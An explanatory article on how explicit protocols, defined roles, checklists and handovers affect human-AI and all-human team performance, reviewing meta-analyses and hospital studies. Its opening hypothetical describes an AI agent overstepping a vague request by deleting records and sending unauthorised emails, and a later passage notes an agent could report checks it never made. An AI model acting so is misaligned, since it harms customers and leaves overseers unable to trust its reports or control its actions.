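# How explicit protocols and defined roles affect the performance of human-AI teams

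## What a team protocol is and how its effect is measured

A team protocol is an agreed set of rules on who does what, in what order and with which checks, when people and artificial intelligence (AI) systems share a task. Without stated rules, the team works under an implicit arrangement, in which roles, checks and permissions take shape as the work goes on. Researchers want to know whether stating the rules reduces errors and improves results, and which rules have this effect. The question has become more pressing with the spread of AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps and use tools to take actions such as running commands or sending messages.

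The phrase "human-AI team" covers very different set-ups. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) sorted 53 experimental papers by how the team members depended on each other, divided roles, led and communicated, and found five distinct kinds of team. Their examples range from one person and a face-recognition system controlling entry to a building, to two people and an AI photographing targets from the air. They doubt that findings from one kind of team carry over to another, and that doubt applies to most of the evidence on protocols.

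### One task under two arrangements

Suppose a company has 5,000 customer records, with duplicates, old addresses and phone numbers in half a dozen formats. An employee gives an AI agent access to the database and types "please clean up the customer records". The agent standardises the phone numbers, merges records that look alike, deletes customers who have bought nothing for three years, and emails several hundred people to ask whether their address is still right. When the employee checks at the end of the afternoon, most of the work is good. But the agent has merged two brothers who live together into one customer, deleted a client who is in a legal dispute with the company, and sent emails that nobody can recall. "Clean up" might include the deletions, but the emails were overreach, an action beyond what the user's request authorised.

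Now the same employee gets the same agent and records, along with a page of rules. The page first sets expectations by stating that the agent is reliable on formats and exact duplicates but often wrong about people who share a surname and an address. It then assigns roles. The agent corrects formats by itself and proposes merges, while the employee decides every merge in which the first names differ. A rule on the order of judgement requires her to mark fifty doubtful pairs before she sees the agent's proposals, so that they don't influence her answers. The page also sets a checkpoint after the first hundred records, meaning a point fixed in advance at which work stops until someone has checked the results. Deleting a record without a backup and sending an email are irreversible actions, whose effects nobody can undo with acceptable effort or expense. For these, the company installs an approval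 gate in the software, which blocks the action until a named person approves it. Finally, the page names the person responsible for errors.

Any of these parts can fail. The stated expectations may be wrong, the checkpoint takes time, and people read approval requests less carefully as they receive more of them (approval fatigue). Roles are also harder to assign than they look. A factory robot's physical form usually determines its job, but *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025), a report on field experiments with AI teammates, points out that agents can do the same mental work as their human colleagues, so it is unclear who should do which tasks. For example, the employee could check phone numbers while the agent decides merges. The AI's autonomy can also vary, from only making suggestions to acting alone. Engineers call these degrees levels of automation.

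In *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI*, Sankaran and Banerjee (2026) studied teams that started without an explicit protocol. They put twelve researchers into three teams and gave them several AI tools and 100 minutes to produce an empirical paper, with no guidance on dividing the labour. Silent observers logged 33 exchanges with the AI and tried to record what the teams did with each output. The teams accepted one and modified five, and the observers recorded no decision for the other 27. Two teams said they had "plowed ahead instead of vetting". About half an hour in, one team made a rule that no AI tool would help design the experiment. The pilot cannot show how the lack of rules affected performance, because it had no comparison group and a blank in the log may mean only that an observer was busy.

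### Augmentation and complementary performance

Measuring a protocol's effect requires a baseline, and two are in common use. Let H be the performance of the human alone, A that of the AI alone, and T that of the team. A team shows augmentation if T is greater than H, and complementary performance, which many papers call synergy, if T is greater than both H and A.

In a hypothetical task, an employee and an AI agent judge whether 200 pairs of customer records are duplicates. The employee alone judges 160 pairs correctly, and the agent alone 180. When the agent proposes an answer and the employee decides, they get 172 right. This is 12 more than the employee gets alone, a gain called augmentation, but 8 fewer than the agent gets alone.

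The loss comes about as follows. The agent is wrong on 20 pairs, and the employee catches 10 of those errors. She also overrules the agent on 18 of the 180 pairs that it had right, and 180 + 10 − 18 = 172. More generally, for a yes-or-no question, let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *c* the share of its errors that the human corrects, and *s* the share of its correct answers that the human spoils. Then

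T = a(1 − s) + (1 − a)c

and the team beats the AI only if c/s is greater than a/(1 − a). For an agent that is right 90% of the time, a/(1 − a) is 9, so the employee must be nine times as likely to reject a wrong proposal as a right one. In the example she was five times as likely. Researchers call the skill in question appropriate reliance: accepting the AI's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. The more accurate the AI, the more of this skill the human needs to add anything.

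The employee and the agent could have done much better than 180. Suppose the employee, working alone, would have been right on 14 of the agent's 20 errors: the ten she caught and four more. If the two had settled on the right answer whenever either of them had it, they would have scored 194. The gap between 194 and their actual score of 172 is process loss, the difference between what a team's members could achieve and what the team achieves, caused by poor coordination. Of the 22 lost pairs, 18 come from overruling good advice. The other four come from automation bias, where the employee followed wrong advice that she would have avoided by herself. Adding members can increase process loss. In the simulated teams of *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), an agent alone scored 0.71 and an unstructured team of three scored 0.63.

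Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, note that synergy is well documented when researchers statistically combine independent human and AI judgements. Neither side sees the other's answer, so nobody has to decide whom to believe. Problems arise when people interact with the system, and a protocol governs how they interact. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) therefore defines complementarity as a property of an interaction under a given protocol, for a given task and dataset. By that definition, whether the employee and the agent have complementarity can depend on the protocol they follow.

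### What the meta-analyses found

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. They found 106, all with real participants, and took 370 effect sizes from them. They used Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Like the employee with her 172 pairs, the average team did better than the human alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of human or AI (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

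Results varied widely around that average. In decision tasks, where people choose among set options or give a number, teams fell short of the better member by 0.27. In creation tasks, such as writing a text, they beat the better member by 0.19. The creation result rests on only 34 effect sizes and is compatible with no gain, but the difference between the two types of task is statistically significant. Whether the human or the AI was better alone mattered more than the type of task. Teams beat both members by 0.46 when the human was better, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better.

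An experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, which Vaccaro and colleagues use as an illustration, shows both patterns. The task changed while the interface, the participant pool and the AI's accuracy (73%) stayed the same. People spotting fake hotel reviews were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI, so they would have done better to follow it every time. People identifying birds were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI, which beat both the people alone and the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI on it. That judgment matters because the human made the final decision in more than 95% of the set-ups they collected.

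Very few of the experiments tried anything else. Just three, with four effect sizes between them, fixed in advance which parts of the work the human and the AI would do:

- Lee and colleagues had physical therapists review an analysis of a patient and feed corrections on particular features to an AI, which then made the assessment. The therapists alone reached 75% accuracy, the AI alone 87% and the combination 93%.
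- Hemmer and colleagues trained a model to estimate how people would classify an image, keep the images on which it was more confident in itself, and pass on the rest. People alone scored 67%, the model 75% and the combination 84%.
- Lai and colleagues had an AI summarise posts and people edit the summaries. On a seven-point scale the edited summaries scored 5.5, better than the AI's 4.7 but worse than the 5.8 of people who wrote their own.

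These four effect sizes averaged 0.22 above the better member, compared with −0.24 for all the other experiments. The interval around the 0.22 runs from −0.42 to 0.87, and the difference was not significant. Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that many decision experiments might have gone better if the AI had done only the parts it was clearly better at. They urge researchers to spend less effort on explanations and confidence displays, neither of which made a significant difference, and more on how to allocate the work. Four effect sizes are too few to justify much beyond further experiments on allocation.

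Some of those have since appeared. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers, read them and extract the numbers. Its October 2026 run covers 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. Teams outperformed the human alone by 0.53. Only 171 of the effect sizes come from experiments that also measured the AI alone, and in those, teams fell short of the better of the human and the AI working alone by 0.35. The newer studies barely overlap with the older ones, so the shortfall is not specific to pre-2023 systems.

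In the new data, experiments with some division of labour had more augmentation (p = 0.005) and more synergy (p = 0.031). This is stronger support than the 2024 review offered, but it is still weak. The researchers tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments that divide the labour may differ from the rest in their tasks, participants or AI. Extraction errors are a smaller concern, because a second AI agent from a different model family rechecked the figures from 30 papers and found no wrong mean, standard deviation or sample size.

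### More information, same result

For years, the usual way to try to improve a human-AI team was to tell the human more about the AI's answer, mainly by explaining it. Several studies reported that explanations raised team accuracy. But in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) pointed out that in the studies they reviewed, the AI alone was more accurate than the team. In one study, people alone detected deceptive reviews with 51% accuracy, the AI with 87% and the team with 75%. Explanations had brought people closer to the AI's accuracy, but they would have done better by accepting all of its answers.

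So Bansal and colleagues made the AI about as accurate as people working alone. They recruited 1,626 online workers for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from the American law school admission test. They picked the items so that the AI got 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions right. For the reviews, a bonus started at 90% accuracy, which participants couldn't reach by just copying the AI. After screening, each condition had about 100 participants. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's recommendation with its confidence, and others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the review or a short written argument.

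On the beer reviews, people alone scored 82% and the AI alone scored 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence scored 89%, which is complementary performance, and those who also saw an explanation of the AI's answer scored 88%. On the other two tasks, too, every team condition beat both human and AI, and adding explanations did not significantly improve on showing confidence alone. Explanations generally made people more willing to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so both *s* and *c* in the formula above fell. On the book reviews, however, explanations helped somewhat when the AI erred. Explanations written by an expert did no better, even though people liked them, so participants' ratings are a poor substitute for measured results. On the beer reviews, 70% of those who saw one version of the expert explanations called the AI's help useful, compared with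 57% of those who saw only confidence.

The AI in these experiments was a small text classifier, now long out of date, and the participants were not specialists. But the experimental design has lasted. It pairs people with an AI of similar accuracy and requires the team to outperform both the person and the AI working alone.

Explanations may still help where people can learn from their mistakes. Berger and colleagues re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found only ten in which participants learned the correct answers as they went along. Teams given explanations beat the better member by 0.30 when they also had this feedback (interval −0.18 to 0.48), but fell short by 0.31 without it. No study had varied the feedback, so something else about those ten papers may account for the gap. Bansal and colleagues also found that explanations added nothing to the confidence score,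 even though participants got feedback after every answer.

### Isolating the effect of a rule

Bansal and colleagues changed the information but not the rule, since in every team condition the AI answered and then the human decided. To isolate a protocol's effect, an experiment must change only the rule and keep the people, the AI and the information the same. "The same people" can mean the same individuals working under both rules, or two groups formed at random. If the company with the untidy records introduces its page of rules in the week it buys a better agent, nobody can tell whether the rules caused the fall in errors. The link between divided labour and synergy in the meta-analyses doesn't isolate a protocol's effect either, because it comes from comparing different experiments.

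Even an experiment designed to test a protocol can measure its effect poorly. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap. They worked in 194 pairs, and each pair had 30 minutes to write a one-page plan for adopting AI in its part of the business. All the pairs had Microsoft Copilot. Half used it as they liked. The other half followed a protocol in which they met by video, talked the plan through, and then had Copilot write the first draft from the transcript. The protocol pairs' documents averaged 10.68 points out of 22, against 15.63 for the free pairs. Only 71 of the 97 protocol pairs produced a document, compared with 93 of the 97 free pairs.

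The two groups had comparable people and the same AI, but they differed in more than the protocol. The free pairs worked in the morning and the protocol pairs in the afternoon. Farach and colleagues calculate that tiredness would need to be about three times as strong as the largest time-of-day effects in the literature to explain the whole gap in scores, though network or room problems in the afternoon could also have contributed. Many protocol pairs never carried out the protocol. Of the 62 with usable reports, 23 could not get a meeting to work and only 22 used Copilot jointly as intended. The AI model that did the grading also gave longer texts higher scores, and the free pairs wrote longer texts. With length held constant, the gap shrinks from 4.96 points to 3.34. Finally, the protocol had Copilot draft from a recorded conversation, without the two employees' unspoken knowledge of the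 company.

The result is therefore a reason for caution about imposing this protocol under these conditions, but it is a poor estimate of the protocol's effect when people follow it. It also shows that explicit rules can't be assumed to help. Farach and colleagues describe a protocol's effect as the benefit of pooling what people know, minus the effort of coordinating. They expect a gain when partners know different things and the technology works, and a loss when meetings fail and the task benefits from one person's depth of knowledge.

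Simulated people and recombined data make the test much easier to pass, because a researcher can run identical cases under each rule. But no real person is using the rule, so nobody can get tired, misread it or ignore it, as many of the Gap pairs did.

### Which errors, and at what cost

Even a clean comparison can mislead if it reports only accuracy. In the earlier example of 200 pairs of records and 28 errors, the employee and the agent might follow a rule of "merge unless the records clearly differ", leaving 4 real duplicates in place (misses) and merging 24 pairs of different people (false alarms). Under "merge only when certain", they might have 24 misses and 4 false alarms. Accuracy is 86% under both rules, but a missed duplicate means a customer gets two copies of a letter, while a false merge can show one customer another's invoices and, without a backup, may be impossible to undo.

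Reporting only one kind of error is worse than reporting accuracy, because even a bad rule can then look perfect. For example, a team that merges every pair has no misses. Time should be reported too. If the cautious rule takes the employee four hours and the loose one takes her one, the company has to decide whether twenty fewer false merges are worth three hours of her day. It needs the time and both error counts from the same trial, since a stricter check often reduces misses but adds false alarms or delay.

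In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues asked for experiments to report time, money and the practical consequences of different errors. They give radiology and bail decisions as cases where a rare mistake can be so harmful that a human may be worth keeping even beside a more accurate AI, provided the human catches those mistakes. Most of the experiments they reviewed could not test this, as many measured only overall accuracy. Bansal and colleagues also measured only overall accuracy, although some of their participants said the highlighted words let them read faster, which accuracy scores don't capture. In the Gap experiment, the average quality of the finished documents leaves out the 26 protocol pairs that had nothing to hand in.

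## What checklists, handovers and briefings did in human teams

Hospitals began testing explicit procedures on human teams long before teams included AI agents. Their studies cover hundreds of thousands of real patients and measure deaths, infections and medical errors, while most human-AI experiments measure correct answers on a test task. One procedure seemed to save many lives in one study but made little difference in a much larger one, so these studies can help explain why protocols fail. Three procedures matter most here. A checklist has a team confirm set items before continuing. A structured handover specifies what one person tells the next when responsibility changes hands. A briefing or debriefing is a short meeting before or after the work.

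### The surgical safety checklist

The World Health Organization (WHO) checklist has 19 items, which the operating team confirms aloud at three checkpoints. Before the anaesthetic, at least a nurse and an anaesthesia professional confirm who the patient is, which operation is planned and where on the body. They also check the oxygen monitor and go over allergies, breathing problems and likely blood loss. Just before the first cut, everyone in the room gives their name and role. The surgeon describes the critical steps, the anaesthesia staff and nurses add their concerns, and the team confirms that the patient has had any necessary antibiotics within the past hour. Before the patient leaves the operating room, the nurse confirms that the needles and sponges have all been counted and that any specimen is labelled with the right name. The team also discusses the patient's recovery.

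Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested a surgical checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle and London to Manila and rural Tanzania. They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with a major complication fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. In the four hospitals in high-income countries, complications fell from 10.3% to 7.1%, but the fall in deaths, from 0.9% to 0.6%, could have been due to chance. In the other four hospitals, deaths fell from 2.1% to 1.0%.

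Besides giving the hospitals a checklist, the researchers told each one where its care fell short, then trained the staff with lectures, a video and a visit. Three hospitals changed where they gave antibiotics, and across all eight the share of patients who got them properly rose from 56% to 83%. Haynes and colleagues tracked six such safety steps, and the share of patients who received all six rose from 34% to 57%.

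Better compliance with those steps can't fully explain the improvement, though. At one of the high-income hospitals, staff already completed all six for 94% of patients and continued to do so, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The new team briefings may have helped there, but nobody measured how well the teams carried them out. The staff may also have worked more carefully because they knew they were in a study (the Hawthorne effect).

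A much larger test followed in Ontario, where hospitals had to report publicly from July 2010 how often they used a checklist, and nearly all of them adopted one. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared operations in the three months before and after adoption at 101 hospitals, more than 200,000 in total. Deaths went from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, and neither change was statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for deaths runs from a 20% reduction in the odds to a 3% increase, which allows for a modest benefit but rules out the near-halving seen in the eight hospitals.

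### Why Ontario saw so little change

The choice of hospitals may explain the different results better than study design does. The eight hospitals had local leaders who wanted the project and managers who agreed to support it, while Ontario's figures cover almost every hospital in the province, whether or not it was keen to take part. The eight-hospital study had no control group, so any other improvements that year would have been credited to the checklist. But the Ontario study also compared outcomes before and after the checklist was introduced, so this weakness alone doesn't explain the difference. Ontario's complication counts also came from administrative records, which miss some complications but are reliable for deaths.

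A randomised trial in Norway gives better evidence. In *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (2015), Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues had five surgical specialties in two hospitals start using the checklist one after another, in random order. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5% in operations where the team completed all three parts. Across all operations after the checklist's introduction, the rate was 12.4%, still a large fall, as they report in *Impact of the World Health Organization Surgical Safety Checklist on Patient Safety*. Deaths went from 1.6% to 1.0%, which was not significant. The trial had only five groups to randomise. Orthopaedic operations also rose from 33% of the total to 55%, but the effect on complications remained after statistical adjustment for this and other differences.

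Leaving out the incomplete checklists matters because teams don't skip checklists at random. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where, compared with before the checklist was introduced, the odds of death were 77% lower for patients whose teams completed it and 57% higher for patients whose teams didn't use it at all. An unused checklist can't have raised the odds of death, so teams probably skipped it in emergencies and with the sickest patients. Comparing complete with incomplete checklists therefore partly compares healthier with sicker patients.

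Ontario's hospitals reported compliance of 98% or more from mid-2010 onwards, but they may also have used the checklist less than that. In *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (2025), Møller, Sørensen and colleagues compared video of 45 gynaecological operations with the patients' records. According to the records, staff had completed 89% of the checklist items, but the video showed 47%. On average, 76% of the people in the room stopped what they were doing to take part. *Surgical safety checklist audits may be misleading* (2021) found 100% compliance in the patients' notes but 3.5% when someone watched. Both studies are small and local, so they don't show what happened in Ontario, but they make its figures hard to trust. Many of the Gap pairs likewise never carried out their protocol.

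*Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?* (2019) is a debate between David Urbach and Justin Dimick on one side and Alex Haynes and Atul Gawande on the other. Haynes and Gawande blame Ontario's results on how the province introduced the checklist. They point to Scotland, where deaths after surgery fell by 39% during a carefully supported national programme, with no such change among patients who had no operation. They also point to South Carolina, where deaths fell by 22% in hospitals that completed a programme of coaching and team training. Urbach and Dimick answer that deaths did not fall across South Carolina as a whole, and that hospitals which finish such a programme differ from the rest in many other ways. Haynes and Gawande accept that teams able to improve are the most likely to adopt the checklist well, but argue that these teams still need a tool.

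Support probably matters, but it isn't a clear-cut explanation either, because 97 of the 101 Ontario hospitals reported using some special intervention or educational programme. The province did not require formal team training. A company that gives its staff a page of rules for working with an AI agent, and then counts the ticked boxes, is in much the same position as Ontario.

The remaining explanation is good baseline care, which can account for at most part of the difference. A checklist can prevent only failures that would otherwise have happened, and the four high-income hospitals in the 2009 study already gave antibiotics routinely in the operating room. Two of them also already confirmed the patient's identity aloud. In Ontario, about 61% of operations were day cases, in which few patients die whatever the team does. But deaths among Ontario's inpatients fell only from 1.71% to 1.58%,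 again not significantly, and complications fell in those four high-income hospitals, one of which was in Toronto.

Reviews published since then have not settled the question. González Mariño (2024), in *Safety of surgery*, assessed three meta-analyses of the WHO checklist. All three found roughly a quarter fewer deaths, as well as fewer complications. But they relied mostly on observational studies and had flaws in how they combined results and checked for unpublished ones, so he rated confidence in them as "critically low". *Effect of the surgical safety checklist on provider and patient outcomes*, a review of 300 studies, found that only 38% described how teams carried out the checklist. Among those, benefits were clearer for staff than for patients.

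The studies make it likely that a checklist reduces complications when a team actually uses it. The effect on deaths is uncertain and probably much smaller than the 2009 figures suggest. It is also unclear which checklist items reduce complications. *Causal Analysis of World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist Implementation Quality* (Haugen, Wæhle and colleagues, 2019), a second analysis of the Norwegian data, looked at operations with all three parts of the checklist complete. Surgical infections fell from 7.4% to 3.6%. The share of patients who got antibiotics before the first cut rose from 54.5% to 63.1%, and the use of warming blankets rose from 35.3% to 42.4%. Increases of that size are unlikely to halve infections by themselves.

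### The structured handover

When one doctor goes home and another takes over, the second knows only what the first passes on. In the best-known study of how to structure this handover, *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*, Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014) introduced a format called I-PASS to trainee doctors at nine children's hospital programmes in the United States and Canada. The letters stand for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by receiver.

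Suppose a day doctor is handing over a child with pneumonia to a night doctor. She says that the child is stable but needs watching, and summarises the illness and treatment so far. She asks him to check a blood result at ten o'clock, and tells him what to do if the child's oxygen level drops. The night doctor then repeats the plan in his own words, which gives her a chance to correct any misunderstanding before she leaves.

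Starmer and colleagues measured errors across 10,740 admissions, for six months before the programme and the same calendar months after it. Medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and injuries caused by errors fell from 4.7 to 3.3. The added structure barely lengthened spoken handovers, which took 2.5 minutes per patient, compared with 2.4 before.

The study had no control group, but two features make its result more convincing than a before-and-after count alone. The doctors who classified each incident did not know which period it came from. Also, injuries that no one could have prevented, which a better handover should not affect, barely changed (3.0 per 100 admissions before, 2.8 after). If the nurses had become less thorough at finding incidents, the recorded rate of these injuries would probably have fallen too.

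Errors fell significantly at only six of the nine sites. At one of the other three, they rose from 22.1 to 26.0 per 100 admissions, though the rise could be due to chance. Handovers improved at all nine sites, including that one. Medication errors, the largest category, did not change significantly. Starmer and colleagues suggest that some sites may have used the programme inconsistently or recorded errors differently, but they could not identify the cause.

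As with the checklist, the format was only one part of what the hospitals introduced. The trainees also had a two-hour workshop, an hour of role play and a computer course, and senior doctors watched their handovers and gave feedback. The study therefore cannot separate the effect of the five-letter format from that of the training and feedback.

Later studies of handovers are mostly weaker. *Daily handover in surgery* reviewed 41 studies published up to April 2023 and found that 93% of them were before-and-after comparisons. More than a quarter tested only a document. When an orthopaedic department adopted a version of I-PASS, its handovers improved and the improvement lasted, but *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* reports no significant change in readmissions, infections or blood clots among about 2,000 patients. *Implementation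 of a PEWS-integrated electronic SBAR handover model for pediatric inpatients* found a larger effect on the handover itself. After children's wards adopted a structured electronic form, the share of handovers containing errors fell from 18.0% to 6.8%, and the time at the bedside fell from 6.0 to 3.9 minutes. The comparison group came from an earlier period, so other changes on the wards may have contributed.

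### Briefings and debriefings

A briefing lets team members compare their plans before they act. The surgical checklist includes one, and before the 2009 study none of the eight hospitals held formal team briefings. Because the hospitals introduced the briefing together with the rest of the checklist, its own effect is unknown.

The evidence on debriefings is more direct. In a debriefing, people go over what they meant to do, what happened and what they will do differently next time. In *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?*, Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013) combined results from 46 samples with 2,136 participants. Those who debriefed outperformed those who didn't by an average of 0.67 standard deviations, which Tannenbaum and Cerasoli translate into an improvement of about 25%. The average was similar for teams and individuals, and for simulations and real work. A debriefing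 comes too late to help the job just finished, so it is useful only if people remember the lesson and meet a similar task again.

### Teams that coordinate without speaking

Experienced teams often work well while saying very little. A nurse who has assisted a surgeon in a hundred operations hands over the clamp before the surgeon asks for it. Rico and colleagues (2008), in *Team Implicit Coordination Processes*, call this implicit coordination, in which members anticipate what their colleagues and the task will need and adjust their own behaviour without discussing or planning it together. This is different from an implicit arrangement, since a team with detailed rules can still do much of its work without talking.

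Talking takes time and attention, which are scarcest in an emergency. Entin and Serfaty (1999), in *Adaptive Team Coordination*, proposed that good teams cope with stress by moving from explicit to implicit coordination, which saves them the effort of asking and answering questions. They trained naval teams to make this shift and tested them in simulated missions. The trained teams improved and outperformed teams without the training. A protocol that required the trained teams to announce every step could have increased process loss.

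However, these teams learned to coordinate silently through deliberate training, so the results don't favour leaving everything unsaid. Implicit coordination works when members have accurate shared expectations about who will do what, in what order, and what each will need. If the surgeon changes the plan without telling the nurse, the nurse will prepare the wrong instrument. Worse, two people who share a false belief can work together smoothly and never discover that it is false.

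Explicit procedures should therefore help most when people have not worked together before, when the plan differs from the usual one, or when someone new takes over. This fits the checklist, whose main pause starts with names and roles, and I-PASS, whose users were trainees. *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* notes that it is not yet known how well the method lasts among more experienced doctors, who may need it less or may mistakenly think they do.

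### What carries over to an AI teammate

None of these studies included an AI teammate, so applying their findings to human-AI teams requires an argument about why the procedures worked. Hughes and Habli question whether findings from one kind of human-AI team apply to another, and there is even more reason to question whether findings from all-human teams apply to human-AI teams.

Some of the conditions do hold for an AI agent, which can read a written procedure in full before every task and doesn't need a two-hour workshop to learn the format. Much of the benefit may also come from what a procedure makes the human do. When the employee from the previous section writes down what "clean up the customer records" covers, she may notice that she hasn't decided whether to keep inactive customers. This can happen whether she is writing for a person or an agent. Repeating the plan should also help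 with an agent. If it first replies that it will delete the records of everyone who has bought nothing for three years, she can correct it before it deletes any.

Shared training is harder to replace. The trainees who used I-PASS had taken the same course and knew from their own work what a colleague on the night shift would need. The employee and the agent have no such common background, so neither can safely leave things out. She may learn the agent's habits over time and come to rely on implicit coordination, which depends mainly on accurate expectations. Those expectations can suddenly become wrong if the company switches to a new model.

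An agent may also have no memory of past shifts. If it starts each session without a record of the last one, only the employee learns from a debriefing, unless somebody writes the lesson into the instructions the agent will read next time. Such an agent needs a full handover every morning, even when it did the previous day's work itself, and the handover has to include things everyone else in the office remembers, such as which customer is in a legal dispute.

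Fear of blame gives people a reason to check carefully. A nurse who confirms a sponge count knows she may have to answer for it if a sponge is left inside the patient. An agent has no job or licence to lose, so it lacks that reason to be careful. Fear also keeps people quiet, and one purpose of the surgical checklist is to make it easier for a nurse to contradict a surgeon. An agent doesn't need courage to object, but it may need instructions on when to do so.

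The gap between recorded and actual checklist use could be wider with an agent than it was in the operating room, because an agent can produce a completed checklist in seconds whether or not it has made the checks. The employee should therefore ask for evidence she can test herself. When the agent reports "backup complete", for example, she can restore ten records from the backup and compare them with the originals.

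## Telling people in advance what the AI can and cannot do

The rules for the customer records open with a warning that the agent is often wrong about people who share a surname and an address. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) calls this a behaviour description, meaning a statement of how an AI performs on particular groups of cases. People who know this can override the AI where it tends to err and rely on it elsewhere.

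In the earlier example, the agent gets 180 of the 200 pairs of records right. Suppose 40 of the pairs share a surname and an address, and 15 of the agent's 20 errors are among them. The employee now decides those 40 herself, with her usual 80% accuracy, and accepts the agent's answer on the other 160. She gets 32 of the 40 right and the agent gets 155 of the 160, so the team scores 187. The agent alone scores 180, and the team scored 172 when she reviewed every proposal without knowing where errors were likely. Most of the gain over 172 comes from her overturning fewer correct answers. If she is equally accurate on all 40 pairs, she corrects 12 of the agent's errors instead of 10, but overturns only 5 of its correct answers instead of 18.

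The statement helps only if it is true. If the agent erred equally often on every kind of pair, only 4 of its errors would fall among the 40. The same division of work would then score 176, and the employee would do better to accept everything.

### Microsoft's guidelines and their tests

The best-documented rules about what to tell users come from Microsoft. Amershi, Weld and colleagues (2019) collected 168 recommendations from industry, public articles and research papers for *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*. They grouped these into 35 concepts and dropped those that were too vague, too narrow or not specific to AI, which left 20 rules. Eleven members of the team then looked for examples of each rule in 13 products and features, and merged, split or removed rules until they had 18.

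Many of the 18 concern product design, such as matching social norms or remembering recent searches. Six would also work as rules for a team:

| Guideline | What it could mean for the customer records |
|---|---|
| Make clear what the system can do | The page lists the agent's jobs, such as correcting formats and proposing merges |
| Make clear how well the system can do it | The page gives the agent's error rate on people who share a surname and an address |
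| Support efficient correction | The employee can undo a merge in one step |
| Scope services when in doubt | The agent leaves a pair to the employee when it is unsure |
| Update and adapt cautiously | The company doesn't switch models halfway through the job |
| Notify users about changes | The employee hears when the model changes and which errors are new |

To test the guidelines, Amershi and colleagues asked 49 design and user-research practitioners to examine 20 popular products, including navigation apps, email services and voice assistants. Each participant looked for places where one product followed or broke each guideline. In their 785 usable judgements, participants said a product followed a guideline 313 times and broke one 277 times. Products broke the guideline on stating how well the system works far more often than they followed it. One participant complained that a navigation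 app did not indicate how accurate its arrival times were.

The researchers then reworded nine guidelines, and eleven experts preferred the new version of all but one. Five of the eleven still found it hard to distinguish "what the system can do" from "how well" it can do it. A team that confuses the two may write down that its agent merges duplicate records but not how often it merges records of different people by mistake.

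These tests show that the guidelines apply to many products and that practitioners mostly understand them. *A Comparative Analysis of Industry Human-AI Interaction Guidelines* (2020) found that Microsoft, unlike Google and Apple, had explained how it developed and evaluated its guidelines. But Amershi and colleagues did not measure whether people make fewer errors when a product follows the guidelines.

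Li, Vorvoreanu and colleagues (2023) later tested how following the guidelines affected users in *Assessing Human-AI Interaction Early through Factorial Surveys*. They ran 18 experiments, one for each guideline, with 1,300 online participants in total. Each participant read short descriptions of two fictional office products, one that followed the guideline and one that broke it. Some read about an AI that performed well and others about one that performed less well. Participants then chose a product and rated their feelings, their trust and the product's quality. Two experiments failed because participants didn't notice the difference between the products.

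In the other 16, following a guideline measurably affected people's ratings. Participants who preferred the product that followed it often mentioned control, reliability or feeling productive, while some chose the other product because they worried about privacy. *Measuring User Experience Inclusivity in Human-AI Interaction via Five User Problem-Solving Styles* (2021), which analysed 1,043 participants in experiments of the same design, likewise found that people generally saw the products that followed the guidelines as more useful. For most guidelines, how well the AI performed made little difference to these effects.

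Neither study measured error rates. Participants only read about the products, so they could not accept a wrong answer or reject a right one. Li and colleagues relied on earlier research for the guidelines' effectiveness and studied how each one changes people's perceptions. The earlier research gives less support to at least one guideline, on explaining the system's behaviour. In the 2021 experiments on explanations, people liked expert explanations that did not make them more accurate.

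Newer guidelines have the same gap. *What Should I Do?* (2026) proposes guidelines for using AI in software engineering. After waiting a year, its researchers surveyed developers at Microsoft, GitHub and the drug company Pfizer to test whether the advice still held, and they kept every guideline. A survey can show that advice still makes sense to developers after a year of change, but measuring its effect on their work requires a different kind of test.

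### Which errors people can learn to expect

One such test, in *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019), used a game about an assembly line. Online workers decided whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. A worker who accepted Marvin's answer earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. The worker could instead press a button that always gave the correct answer but paid nothing. The game generated the correct answers at random, so workers could not become good at spotting defects and could earn money only by learning when Marvin erred.

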